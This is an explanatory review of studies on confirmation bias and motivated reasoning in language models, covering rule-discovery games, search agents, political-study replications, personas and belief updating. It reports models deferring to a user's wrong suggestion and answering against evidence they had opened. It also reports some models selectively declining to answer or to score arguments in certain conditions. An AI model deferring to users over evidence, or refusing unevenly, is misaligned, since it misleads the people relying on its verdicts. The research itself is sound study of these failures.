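Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, pointed out that trying an example that fits a guess can also refute the guess. Suppose a student guesses that the rule for a set of three numbers is "increasing by two" and tries 1, 3, 5. The wrong guess survives if the true rule is "increasing numbers", because 1, 3, 5 fits that rule too, but it is refuted if the true rule is "three even numbers". If the true rule is "consecutive even numbers", only a triple that fits the guess can refute it, because every triple that breaks "increasing by two" also breaks the true rule.

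Trying examples that ought to work is therefore a reasonable habit. It misleads people when their guess is narrower than the true rule, and Wason designed his task to make this happen. Klayman and Ha also describe a version in which the experimenter labelled each triple "DAX" or "MED" instead of answering yes or no. People did much better, even though they tried even fewer triples that contradicted their guesses. They treated the task as a search for two rules and tried examples that should fit each one.

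The same distinction applies to an AI judge that thinks the death penalty deters murder. If it looks up murder rates in the states that execute people, it is running a fitting test, but the test is fair because the rates may turn out to be high. If it searches for "studies showing that the death penalty deters murder", it is much less likely to be proved wrong, because a search engine tends to return documents that resemble the query, whereas Wason answered honestly whatever the student hoped to hear.

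### Language models and hidden rules

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a version of the task to eleven model configurations. Three Qwen3 models accounted for six of these, because each was tested with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out its thinking before answering. The others included GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since surpassed.

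The researchers tested the models on 16 rules in groups of four. Each game began with a triple of numbers that fitted all four rules in a group. For example, 97, 67, 37 fits "all prime numbers", "contains a prime", "all positive" and "non-increasing", and any of these could be the hidden rule. There were five starting triples per group and 80 games in total. In each of up to 45 rounds, the model stated its current guess, proposed a triple and learned whether the triple followed the hidden rule. It received no feedback on the guess. The model succeeded if it stated the right rule at any point.

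The measure of confirmation bias is close to Wason's:

$$\text{I:C}=\frac{\sum_e I_e}{\sum_e C_e}$$

Here $e$ is a game, $I_e$ is the number of triples in it that contradict the model's current guess (incompatible), and $C_e$ is the number that fit it (compatible). The count stops once the model states the right rule. A ratio of 0.25 means one incompatible triple for every four compatible ones. Wason compared each reason with all the student's later triples, so his ratios are not directly comparable with these.

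Without any special instructions, success rates ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen3 model without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every configuration ran more fitting tests than contradicting ones, with a ratio of contradicting to fitting tests between 0.14 and 0.72. Across models and prompts, configurations with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often, as Wason's students had. However, the three Qwen3 models found the rule more often with reasoning, even though their ratios fell.

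| Model | Success without reasoning | Success with reasoning | Ratio without reasoning | Ratio with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Reasoning must therefore have helped in some other way, perhaps by producing better guesses from the same answers. The ratio may also be partly a result of failure, because a model stuck on one wrong idea keeps testing it for all 45 rounds, and every test counts toward the ratio.

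Klayman and Ha's objection applies to some of these games. Jhaveri and colleagues accept the general point but reply that their hidden rules are mostly broad, like Wason's. Yet if the hidden rule is "all prime numbers" and the model guesses "contains a prime", only a test that fits the guess, such as 3, 4, 6, can refute it. A triple with no primes gets a no under both the hidden rule and the guess, so a model with a low ratio is testing sensibly in such a game.

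A smaller experiment suggests that models often run few contradicting tests because they haven't thought of an alternative. The researchers gave the three Qwen3 models, in reasoning mode, a list of rules that fitted the starting triple and told them that each was equally likely. The ratios were 0.55, 0.87 and 1.00, compared with 0.15, 0.19 and 0.14 in the main experiment. The comparison is rough because these games allowed only four tests. But the models readily tested rival rules when shown them, so the low ratios in the main experiment may be due as much to not thinking of alternatives as to bias.

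### Instructions and training borrowed from human studies

Jhaveri and colleagues tried two instructions that had helped people. In one, they told the model to pick a feature of an example and test a triple with the opposite feature. If the numbers in the example are all even, the model might try odd ones. In the other, they used the DAX and MED labels and asked the model to find both rules.

With these instructions, average success rose from 42% to 56% across the six reasoning configurations, the only ones included in the figure in the paper's abstract. Across all eleven configurations, average success in the published results rose from about 32% to about 39%. For models without reasoning, the opposites instruction raised success by 6 percentage points and the two-rule version lowered it by 6. Qwen3-32B without reasoning fell from 33% to 10% when it had to find two rules.

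The ratio rose in 18 of 22 comparisons. Some of that rise is compliance, because the opposites instruction ends with a direction to test triples that contradict the model's current idea. The extra contradicting tests don't fully explain the extra success. With the opposites instruction, the reasoning model QwQ-32B's success rate improved from 50% to 59%, while its ratio barely changed, from 0.36 to 0.37. When the candidate rules were listed, the same instruction roughly doubled the ratios of the two larger Qwen3 models, to 1.91 and 2.05, but one model's success rate stayed at 79% and the other's rose only from 77% to 79%. If the instruction works mainly by getting the model to consider new possibilities, it would help little once the model has a list of them.

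The researchers then trained Qwen3 models to search this way without the instruction. They recorded 72,000 tests that a model proposed under the opposites instruction and trained a model to imitate them when given only the ordinary prompt. The final evaluation used different rules from those in training. All results below are for reasoning mode without the instruction.

| Model | Trained to imitate | Success before | Success after | Ratio before | Ratio after |
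|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Itself, with the instruction | 21% | 35% | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, without the instruction | 21% | 44% | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, with the instruction | 21% | 59% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-32B | Itself, with the instruction | 41% | 64% | 0.14 | 0.33 |

The small model's gain from imitating itself narrowly missed statistical significance. It improved most when it imitated the larger model given the instruction, but it made well over half of that gain when the larger model had no instruction. Much of the improvement therefore came from imitating a stronger model, and the instruction added to it.

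The larger model's new habit carried over to a different puzzle, in which players put objects on a machine to work out which ones switch it on and by what rule. The model's success rate rose from 57% to 77%, but the untrained model reached 86% when given a version of the opposites instruction for this puzzle. The small models showed no significant gain.

The researchers gave the models competition mathematics problems, told them when an answer was wrong, and let them retry up to five times. The small model that had imitated itself eventually solved 60% of one set of problems, compared with 33% for the untrained version, and 40% of a harder set, compared with 30%. The larger model's gains were not significant. Jhaveri and colleagues read this as a sign that reduced confirmation bias carries over to other tasks. But the trained model had also practised long exchanges in which it revised its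 ideas after feedback, which alone could make it better at retrying. A fair comparison would include a model trained on the same number of games without the opposites instruction.

### Searching with a wrong suggestion

Unlike a player in the number task, which produces its own evidence, a judge usually has to find documents that other people wrote. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) reports an experiment closer to that situation. The experiment uses small fictional worlds, each with a question and 19 to 29 short documents. A program invented the names and facts, so a model cannot remember the answers from its training.

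In one world, the question is who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. First-hand records from the time correctly name Dagny Vantiel, while later records name Maren Corvane. Worlds of this type have three documents for each candidate, along with unrelated ones. The model has a keyword search that returns up to three documents, each with a title and a snippet of about nine words, and a tool that opens one document in full. It can use the tools eight times before it has to answer.

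Xiao and Yu compared the bare question with a version in which the user suggests Corvane, admits to being unsure and asks the model to check. A model could then go wrong at three points:

- **Opposing evidence not retrieved.** The model searches for Corvane's name together with the title of the tables. The results contain only the later records, and Vantiel's name never comes up.
- **Opposing evidence not opened.** A first-hand record appears in the results, but the model opens only the documents that name Corvane.
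- **Opposing evidence opened and not used.** The model reads a first-hand record that names Vantiel and still answers Corvane.

The researchers could separate these failures because they had labelled every document in advance and logged each time a model searched or opened a document. They tested each of ten models on 200 worlds. The table shows the losses, in percentage points, that came with the wrong suggestion. Negative numbers are slight gains.

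| Model | Loss of accuracy | Fewer worlds with opposing evidence retrieved | Fewer worlds with opposing evidence opened | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | Not retrieved |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | Not retrieved |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | Not opened |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | Opened and not used |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | Opened and not used |
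| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | Opened and not used |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | No detected effect |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | No detected effect |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | No detected effect |

Xiao and Yu left out the tenth model, Claude Fable 5, because it returned too many empty answers and returned them about twice as often without the suggestion as with it.

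Models can lose similar amounts of accuracy for different reasons. Luna retrieved opposing evidence in 76% of worlds without the suggestion and in about 20% with it. Yet Sol never gave the suggested answer in the 66 worlds where it opened a document naming the right candidate, and Luna gave it in only about one in eight of its 41 such worlds. These two models mostly used opposing evidence well when they found it, so a test that supplied the documents could easily have missed the problem with their searches.

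GLM-5 searched almost as well with the suggestion as without it. But in the worlds where it opened opposing evidence, the suggestion raised the share of answers naming the wrong candidate from 1% to 25%. This resembles the judges that confirmed a database migration and then deferred to an expert's note. MiniMax answered wrongly in 23% of the worlds where it opened opposing evidence even without the suggestion, and in 45% with it. "Opened and not used" also includes whatever doesn't fit the other two categories, so it covers models that made smaller mistakes earlier in the search. MiniMax, for example, also opened slightly less opposing evidence.

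### Repeated words, trust and belief

The search failures in Luna and Sol may have happened because the models copied a word from the question into their queries. With the wrong suggestion, the share of queries containing the suggested name rose from 14% to 79% for Luna and from 15% to 68% for Sol. The tool ranks documents by matching words, so a query with Corvane's name in it brings up documents that name Corvane. The models may instead have wanted to confirm the suggestion, and Xiao and Yu acknowledge that their data cannot separate the two explanations.

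Searching for the suggested name is also a natural way to check a suggestion. In a real archive, a search for a mistaken attribution might find nothing, which would count against it. Here the documents naming Corvane always exist, so the search tends to confirm the mistake, much as Wason kept answering yes to number sequences that increased by two.

To test whether the model believes the user's suggestion or only copies its words into the search, an experiment could have the user say that the answer is probably *not* Maren Corvane. If the model still retrieved mostly documents about her, the name would be determining the results, whatever the model thought of the suggestion. Using a search tool that matches meanings rather than words would be another useful check. Whether the cause was copying or belief, a user who relied on the answer would have been misled, because the model missed the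 documents it needed.

The design also cannot show that the models were protecting a belief of their own, because the suggestion came from the user, and the models may have trusted it or tended to agree with the user. When the user suggested the right answer instead, accuracy rose by between 2 and 30.5 points. Luna gained the most, and it had also lost the most from wrong suggestions, which looks more like deference to the user than attachment to a prior belief.

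In another version, the model had to state its own hypothesis before searching. This made no detectable difference for eight of the nine models and improved accuracy for GLM-5. However, a model has no real basis for a hypothesis about an invented book, so its guess may have been too tentative for it to favor.

Xiao and Yu found a similar result in a separate experiment, which began each search with a record of ten unproductive steps and measured whether the model changed direction. Seven of the nine models were 4 to 17 points less likely to change direction after this record than after an equally long record of neutral steps. The difference was 63.5 points for Qwen3-Next, and there was none for MiniMax. Describing the earlier work as the model's own rather than a previous assistant's made no detectable difference, so the models did not seem more likely to continue on an unproductive path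 because it was their own.

### Telling a model to look for opposing evidence

Xiao and Yu tried two corrective instructions on six of the models, always with the wrong suggestion in place. The first told the model to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering. The second told it to open at least one source for each candidate it had seen. The changes below are in percentage points.

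| Model | Opposing evidence opened, after "search against" | Accuracy, after "search against" | Opposing evidence opened, after "read both sides" | Accuracy, after "read both sides" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
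| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

Telling the models to search for opposing evidence restored nearly all of the accuracy Sol had lost and about two-thirds of what Luna had lost. Telling them to read both sides helped less, probably because a model that has seen only Corvane's name can follow that instruction without looking for another candidate.

GLM-5 improved by 30 points while opening almost the same amount of opposing evidence, so the instruction must have changed how it used documents it was already reading. The suggestion had lowered its score by 21 points, so the instruction did more than undo that loss.

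MiniMax opened opposing evidence more often and became less accurate. Xiao and Yu do not establish why. The reason may be that the instruction to search against the leading hypothesis also applied when MiniMax had the right answer. A model that has settled on Vantiel and then looks for evidence against her will find three documents that name Corvane. A developer who measured only how often a judge opened opposing evidence would have recorded the change as an improvement.

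These results are exploratory, and the researchers tested the instructions only when the user was wrong. A model told to search for evidence against a correct suggestion might abandon a right answer, just as the warning against false expert notes removed many useful corrections. A developer would want to test either instruction with right suggestions, wrong suggestions and no suggestion before adopting it. The MiniMax results suggest also testing it on the specific model that will use it.

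### The order of search results

A search engine also influences what a model reads first. In another set of worlds, Xiao and Yu fixed the first page of results to contain one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one unrelated document. They then swapped the order of the two relevant documents. Each model could use its tools only three times.

In one of these worlds, the question is who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three of the 20 documents support Ines Ashdown, who is the right answer. Two support Maren Morrow, and the other 15 are unrelated. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 searched once, opened one document for each candidate, and reported that the sources conflicted.

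Putting the wrong document first made nine of the ten models more likely to give the wrong answer. The increase was 8 points for GLM-5, 26 for Opus 5, 45.5 for Sol and 66 for MiniMax. The result for Fable 5 is uncertain because some of its answers are missing. The effect on GLM-5 was small partly because it declined to choose in 89% of its runs.

Here too, models went wrong at different steps. When the wrong document came first, Opus opened the right one in only 58 of 200 worlds. It never gave the wrong answer in those 58, but it did in about 40% of the other 142. Sol nearly always opened the right document but still gave the wrong answer in 69% of those cases.

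These figures are easy to overinterpret. A model that searches once and opens both relevant documents has used all three of its calls and has one document supporting each side. Haiku's refusal to choose was a fair response to that evidence. The models that did choose seem to have sided with whichever document came first, which is arbitrary but does not require favouring either side of the dispute.

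Xiao and Yu also gave the models all five relevant documents in full, without a search tool. Order then had a detectable effect only in Qwen3-Next, where it was 7.5 points. This does not prove that searching makes models sensitive to order, because three of the five documents support the right answer, which gives the models a reason to prefer it. Xiao and Yu therefore present the result as a reference point. The practical concern is that a search engine's ranking could decide a judge's verdict when the evidence the judge has read is close to evenly balanced.

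### From invented documents to real disputes

The fictional worlds make the three failures easy to separate, but they differ greatly from a real dispute, such as the one about the death penalty. The typical document is 17 or 18 words long, and a nine-word snippet can reveal its answer, so a model may know what a document says without opening it. A study of deterrence may run to dozens of pages, and its title often reveals little about how good its method is, so the choice of which studies to open would matter much more in a real dispute.

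None of the questions is disputed either. Each has one right answer, and the researchers defined opposing evidence as the documents that support that answer. On a disputed question, a researcher would have to define opposing evidence without knowing which side is right. The topics were also invented, so the models had no earlier view to favor.

The method could still transfer. Suppose a researcher gives a model a fixed collection of ten studies of similar quality on whether the death penalty deters murder, five on each side, and asks it to judge the question. In one run, the user suggests that it does; in another, that it does not; and in a third, the user makes no suggestion. If the model opens mostly studies that agree with the user in the first two runs, the suggestion is influencing which studies it opens. If it opens mostly studies from the same side in all three, it probably leans that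 way on its own. The researcher would need to vary the order of the results and word each suggestion so that its terms appear equally often in both sets of studies. Otherwise, ranking or repeated words could produce the same patterns.

This test can be used on questions with no agreed answer, but it requires a log of the search, and commercial search systems often show users only an answer and the sources it cites.

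## Human bias experiments repeated on models

Several researchers have given language models the same materials that psychologists and political scientists gave to people, then compared the answers. A mismatch could mean that models reason differently from people, or that the human result was never reliable, so the human findings need checking first.

### How firm the human findings are

The 1979 capital punishment experiment is known for two results. The students rated the two studies unequally, and they reported that their views had become stronger.

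Later studies support the finding of unequal ratings. Edwards and Smith found them when people judged arguments, and Koehler found them among scientists. The claim that mixed evidence drives people further apart has less support. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, the political scientists Guess and Coppock tested a closely related claim with three survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment. They found no sign that people who read evidence against their view became more attached to it.

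Guess and Coppock's design was also better suited to the question, because they randomly assigned people different evidence and compared the groups. In the 1979 experiment, every student read one study on each side, so there was no comparison group.

The two results are compatible, because someone can think poorly of an opposing study and still move a little towards its conclusion. A researcher testing a judge model therefore has to measure both how the model rates a study and how far its position moves after reading it.

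### Four political studies repeated on ten models

*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four studies of how Americans form opinions about policies. The original studies were published between 2013 and 2016 and had 8,558 participants in total. Each tried to give some participants a directional goal and others an accuracy goal, in Kunda's sense.

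| Topics | Conditions | Source of the directional goal | Result in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2007 energy law | 15 | Telling people they would have to justify their party affiliation | They agreed more with their party |
| Fracking and carbon nanotubes | 12 | Politicised doubts about the science | Support fell, and warnings or corrections raised it again |
| Oil drilling and the DREAM Act, an immigration bill | 26 | Describing the parties as polarised | They followed their party, but only when told the parties were polarised |
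| Tax cuts and an education bill | 20 | Polarised parties, and a personal stake in the policy | Party endorsements, polarisation and personal stakes all affected opinions |

Accuracy goals had uneven effects. In the energy study, telling people they would have to justify their opinion made no difference compared with the control group. In the fracking and nanotube study, a prompt to be accurate, combined with a correction, helped. Kunda found the same mixed results in older experiments.

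Each result in the table comes from a single study. James Druckman, a political scientist, worked on three of these studies and on the repetition with models. The models are therefore compared with a fairly narrow set of human results.

Pate and colleagues tested ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and Qwen, mostly small or inexpensive ones such as GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Qwen3-8B. They collected at least 44 answers for each condition where they could, averaged them, and asked whether the models' averages rose and fell across the conditions as people's had. Their measure was Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. Leaving ties aside, it is

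$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of conditions that the model and the people put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means perfect agreement and −1 a complete reversal.

Only three models answered often enough for a comparison with all four studies.

| Model | Energy law | Fracking and nanotubes | Drilling and DREAM Act | Tax cuts and education |
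|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.53 | 0.50 | −0.26 | 0.19 |
| o3-mini | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.08 |

The first row contains both the highest and the lowest correlation in the main results. GPT-4o mini put about 76% of the pairs in the same order as people did where the correlation was 0.53, and about 37% where it was −0.26. The researchers could calculate 22 correlations across all ten models, and three were significantly positive. They conclude that models do not appear to mimic human motivated reasoning.

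A low correlation between a model's answers and people's is not evidence that the model is fair. The correlation reflects everything that differed between conditions, including the topic and the strength of the arguments, so a model could follow party cues strongly and still match people badly. A perfectly fair judge would also match them badly, since the people were following their parties. To find out whether party cues sway a model, a researcher would need to compare its answers with and without each cue.

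The manipulation also may not work on these models at all. Pate and colleagues call their models "base LLMs", meaning that the prompt doesn't give them a persona, or identity to adopt. (Elsewhere the phrase usually means a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions.) A model without a persona has no party affiliation to justify, so warning it that it will have to justify one probably has little effect. Where the human studies reported results by party, the researchers compared the models with Democrats, because earlier work had found that most models lean left. But a model may agree with many Democratic positions without giving any weight to what Democratic leaders endorse.

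In the fracking and nanotube study, almost all the models supported the technology in every condition. When support is close to 100%, a correction or a warning cannot raise it much, and small differences between conditions determine the ranking.

### What the missing answers mean

Ten models and four studies should have produced 40 correlations, but 18 are missing because the researchers excluded a model from an analysis if more than 10% of its expected answers were absent from any condition. This rule excluded Claude 4.5 Haiku from all four comparisons of opinions.

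In many of these cases the model declined to answer, for example by writing that an AI has no opinion on the matter. In the drilling and DREAM Act study, six models failed to answer significantly more often in the control conditions, which gave them no arguments to consider. In the energy study, Claude 3 Haiku failed to answer only when the prompt tried to induce a directional goal, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku failed mostly when the prompt mentioned no goal.

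Some results may be missing because the model ran out of room before reaching an answer. Models with a reasoning mode, which account for 11 of the 18 missing results, had trouble answering within 1,000 tokens (the units of text a model produces). The researchers raised the limit to 2,000, but that may still have been too low for some of these models.

Whatever the cause of the refusals, the missing answers weaken the comparison because they are not a random sample. If a model declines mainly when it has no arguments to draw on, the remaining answers come mostly from the conditions where it was most likely to take a side. Selective refusal could also be a fault in itself. A judge model that scores arguments for one side but declines to score comparable arguments for the other treats the two unequally, and an average of the scores it gave would not reveal this.

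The researchers reran the studies with five models that had no reasoning mode and asked them to give reasons before the number. Most of the refusals disappeared, but the models' answers did not match people's any better. Gemini 2.0 Flash now had a correlation of −0.41 on the drilling and DREAM Act study, so its opinions tended to move in the opposite direction from Democrats'.

### Argument ratings that do not match opinions

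Two of the studies also asked people to rate the arguments for and against each policy. Pate and colleagues used these ratings to check whether models favored a policy more when they rated its supporting arguments above the opposing ones. Among people, the correlation between opinion of the policy and this difference in argument ratings was 0.79 in the first study and 0.90 in the second. Among models, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.77 in the first and from 0.19 to 0.66 in the second.

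The researchers read this as inconsistency, and some of it probably is. When the models had to give reasons first, GPT-4o mini's figures rose from 0.53 to 0.79 and from 0.39 to 0.65, which suggests that its opinions had previously depended little on the arguments.

But a close match isn't obviously good in a judge. People may form their opinion from the arguments, or they may rate the arguments by whether they support an opinion they already hold, as the students did in 1979. The high human figures could reflect both. A good debate judge should be able to say that the side it disagrees with argued better, and a judge that often did so would score low on this measure.

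The ratings themselves are more worrying. In the drilling and DREAM Act study, the original researchers had written strong and weak arguments, so a sound judge should have rated the strong ones higher. o3-mini and Mistral Small 4 roughly did so on drilling, but only Gemini 2.0 Flash did on the DREAM Act. In the tax and education study, the arguments stayed the same and only the information about parties and personal stakes changed, yet most models' ratings varied considerably between conditions. Some of that variation will be chance, since each condition had about 45 to 50 answers, but the comparison comes close to testing whether a judge's score for an argument depends on who else supports the conclusion, which a developer would want to know.

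In the drilling and DREAM Act study, where the arguments differed in strength, six of the seven models with enough answers gave ratings that had a significant positive correlation with people's, between 0.38 and 0.52. In the tax and education study, where only the context differed, none of seven models showed such a correlation. The models seem to have shared some of people's reactions to the arguments but few of their reactions to party cues.

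### Does a partisan persona reveal bias or imitation?

If a model without a party ignores party cues, the next step is to test whether assigning it an identity changes its behaviour. Pate and colleagues cite two experiments in which such prompts changed the results in ways that resembled motivated reasoning. Dash and colleagues (2025) assigned personas with traits such as political affiliation and gender, and Cho and colleagues (2025) assigned an occupation and a goal. Dash and colleagues call the behaviour "human-like motivated reasoning" in their title.

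Pate and colleagues got a different result when they reran the fracking and nanotube study with personas built from the original participants' age, race, income, party, ideology and several other characteristics. The personas changed the models' answers, but every correlation with the human results was below 0.24 and none was significant. Both findings can be true, because a persona may push a model towards its supposed side without making it react to politicised science, warnings and corrections as real people did. The rerun also covers only one study, on which the models had already done badly.

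Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, studied a simpler kind of persona on a larger scale. They told six small open-weight models to act as a typical, left-leaning or right-leaning social media user and rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to endorse a text. The texts were 7,730 tweets about the war in Ukraine and 3,532 passages from news articles. Half of each set used one of four persuasion techniques: slogans, name-calling, loaded language, or appeals to fear or prejudice. The table gives the average scores that their statistical model estimated.

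| Texts | Typical user | Left-leaning user | Right-leaning user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets without the techniques | 2.92 | 3.36 | 3.43 |
| Tweets with them | 2.10 | 2.41 | 3.43 |
| News without the techniques | 3.18 | 3.15 | 3.39 |
| News with them | 3.05 | 3.04 | 3.55 |

The two partisan personas' ratings differed by less than a tenth of a point on ordinary tweets and by a full point on tweets that used a persuasion technique. The gap grew because only the left-leaning persona marked the persuasive tweets down. It grew less for news, from about a quarter of a point to half a point.

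The personas could be reacting to the tweets' positions rather than their propaganda techniques, because the tweets are not matched pairs. Those with slogans and name-calling may also take different positions from those without. The result therefore doesn't establish that a right-leaning judge is lenient toward propaganda. Antelmi and colleagues mention earlier research suggesting that outlets of different political orientations rely on different techniques. Their results also varied by topic. Differences between personas were large on border security and smaller or more mixed on a disease outbreak.

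It is hard to infer a judge's own bias from a persona result, because a model told to be a right-leaning user and asked what it would endorse has been asked to predict another person's behaviour. If right-leaning users would endorse the tweet, a high score is the correct answer and is not evidence that the model is prejudiced. Antelmi and colleagues make a similar point in their limitations, where they treat the persona as an experimental condition, not as evidence that a model has a stable political identity or beliefs.

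The imitation may also be inaccurate. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) gave models personas and then tested them on reasoning problems to which the persona was irrelevant. A physically disabled persona scored on average 33% lower than an able-bodied one. Nobody reasons worse because of a physical disability, so the model was imitating a stereotype. A partisan persona may likewise be a caricature that treats evidence more one-sidedly than the people it is meant to represent.

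To help separate the two explanations, a researcher could ask a model without a persona to predict how a typical Republican would rate a study's method, then give the model a Republican persona and ask it to rate the method as fairly as it can. If the two sets of scores were the same, the model would probably be predicting a Republican's ratings in both cases. If the instruction to be fair made the model's ratings fairer, the model could evidently set the role aside. If the ratings stayed one-sided despite the instruction, that would be closer to what people mean by bias, although the model might still be playing someone who tries to be fair and fails.

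Deleting the persona from the prompt removes a bias that the model was imitating, but not one it acquired in training. Both kinds have the same effect on a user who receives the verdict. A developer who gives a judge a persona should check how else the persona changes its verdicts.

### Good news, bad news and slot machines

Political studies mix beliefs about facts with loyalty and values. Experiments on belief updating are simpler. They record an estimate, supply new information and measure how much the estimate changes. The best-known finding in humans is that people change their estimates more after good news than after bad news.

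In an experiment by Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), people estimated their own risk of misfortunes such as cancer or robbery, learned the average risk, and estimated again. They changed their estimates more after good news, when the average was lower than their first estimate, than after bad news, when it was higher. Critics, notably Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), replied that the pattern could be a statistical artefact. In their simulations, unbiased people could appear optimistic, partly because most of the misfortunes were unlikely and a low estimate has more room to rise than to fall. Researchers still dispute the size of the effect in humans, and even whether it exists.

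Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, looked for something similar in Claude v1.3, a model now several generations old. The model chose between pairs of slot machines in imaginary casinos and saw what its choice had paid. The researchers fitted its choices with a standard learning rule:

$$V_{t+1}=V_t+\alpha\,(r_t-V_t)$$

Here $V_t$ is the model's expected payout from a machine, $r_t$ is what the machine paid, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, the fraction of the difference $r_t - V_t$ that is added to the expected payout. The learning rate could differ between payouts that were better than expected and payouts that were worse.

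The rates were 0.87 for good surprises and 0.10 for bad ones. If the model's estimate is 25 cents, a payout of 50 cents would raise it to about 47 cents, while a payout of nothing would lower it only to about 22. People in an earlier experiment with the same design also had unequal rates, but the gap was smaller.

Two variations show that this was not simple optimism. When the model was also told what the other machine would have paid, it learned more from bad news about that machine than from good news. Good news about its choice and bad news about the alternative both imply that it chose well, so the researchers call the pattern confirmation bias. When the prompt said that "someone else" had played a machine, the difference in learning from good and bad news disappeared.

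In their last experiment, they trained small networks from scratch to win as much as possible in these games, and the networks developed the same lopsided learning. It may therefore be a good strategy for a gambler rather than a flaw, since a gambler needs to pick the better machine and doesn't need an accurate estimate of each one. A judge does need accurate estimates, so this would not excuse a judge that learned about the death penalty in the same way.

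The learning rates are also inferred from the model's choices, since nobody asked it what it expected. If a model tends to repeat its last choice, the fitted rates may make it look as if it learns less from losses. The results suggest confirmation bias, but the experiment doesn't involve claims, sources or arguments.

### Patients who get worse or better

In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) asked models directly for probabilities. They used the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom later went on a ventilator. At intervals during each patient's first day, a model estimated the chance that the patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours.

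To test good and bad news, Zeng and Zhang took 4,545 of these moments, kept the earlier estimate fixed, and changed the new breathing measurements at three strengths to make the patient appear to be getting worse or better. They ran this part only on Qwen3-8B, a small model. The table shows the average movement in percentage points.

| Strength of the change | Rise after worsening | Fall after improvement | Difference | Difference after correction for room |
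|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 16.4 | 11.7 | 4.8 | −0.03 |
| Moderate | 30.9 | 18.7 | 12.1 | 0.06 |
| Strong | 45.2 | 25.6 | 19.7 | 0.16 |

The last column corrects for the problem that Shah and colleagues raised about people. An estimate of 30% can rise by 70 points but fall by only 30, so Zeng and Zhang divided each change by the largest change possible in that direction. A rise of 35 points and a fall of 15 therefore count as equal, because each is half the possible change. After this correction, the model reacted slightly more to subtle improvements than to subtle deteriorations, but it still reacted more to deteriorations when the change was moderate or strong.

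This correction is sensible, but under Bayes' rule, equally strong evidence for and against a claim doesn't generally use equal shares of the room above and below the estimate. Suppose a fair reader starts at 30%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises its estimate to 56%, using about 38% of the room above. Evidence with a ratio of 1/3 lowers it to 12.5%, using 58% of the room below. The raw movements would make this reader look biased towards bad news, and the corrected ones would make it look biased towards good news. Above 50%, both apparent biases reverse.

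The calculation makes one of Zeng and Zhang's results more convincing. They divided the strong-evidence cases into four groups by the earlier estimate, and the corrected bias towards bad news was 0.32 in the group with the lowest estimates, compared with 0.04 to 0.07 in the others. At low estimates, a fair reader of equally strong evidence should have shown the opposite. Comparing log-odds would have been a cleaner test for all four groups.

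The remaining difficulty is that the researchers matched the size of the changes, but changes of equal size may not be equally strong evidence, as measured by their likelihood ratios. A patient whose blood oxygen falls from 95% to 80% is in serious trouble, but no rise from 95% could be equally reassuring, because the scale stops at 100%. Part of the asymmetry could therefore be medically justified.

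In another test, Zeng and Zhang kept the evidence the same and changed only the earlier estimate in the prompt. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 points. The increase was 24 points in a second set of patients, for whom the estimate was the risk of needing drugs to support their blood pressure.

A previous estimate can be useful evidence, but here it added little. The model could already see a summary of the last 24 hours of measurements, so an estimate based on those same measurements should not have counted as further evidence. The model's estimates were also barely better than chance. In pairs of patients where only one would soon need a ventilator, it gave that patient the higher estimate about 55% of the time. When the model saw its own real earlier estimates, its error grew in 46% of cases and shrank in 30%. In the wider comparison, seeing their earlier estimates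 increased the average error of all eight models, by 0.4 to 3.6 points.

Telling Qwen3-8B that the earlier estimate might be wrong or out of date reduced the estimate's influence by only 1.3 points and slightly increased the average error. Zeng and Zhang warn against calling any of this human-like anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen. Their experiment shows that an earlier number in the input changes the model's next number, but not how.

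### When an experiment contradicts a hypothesis

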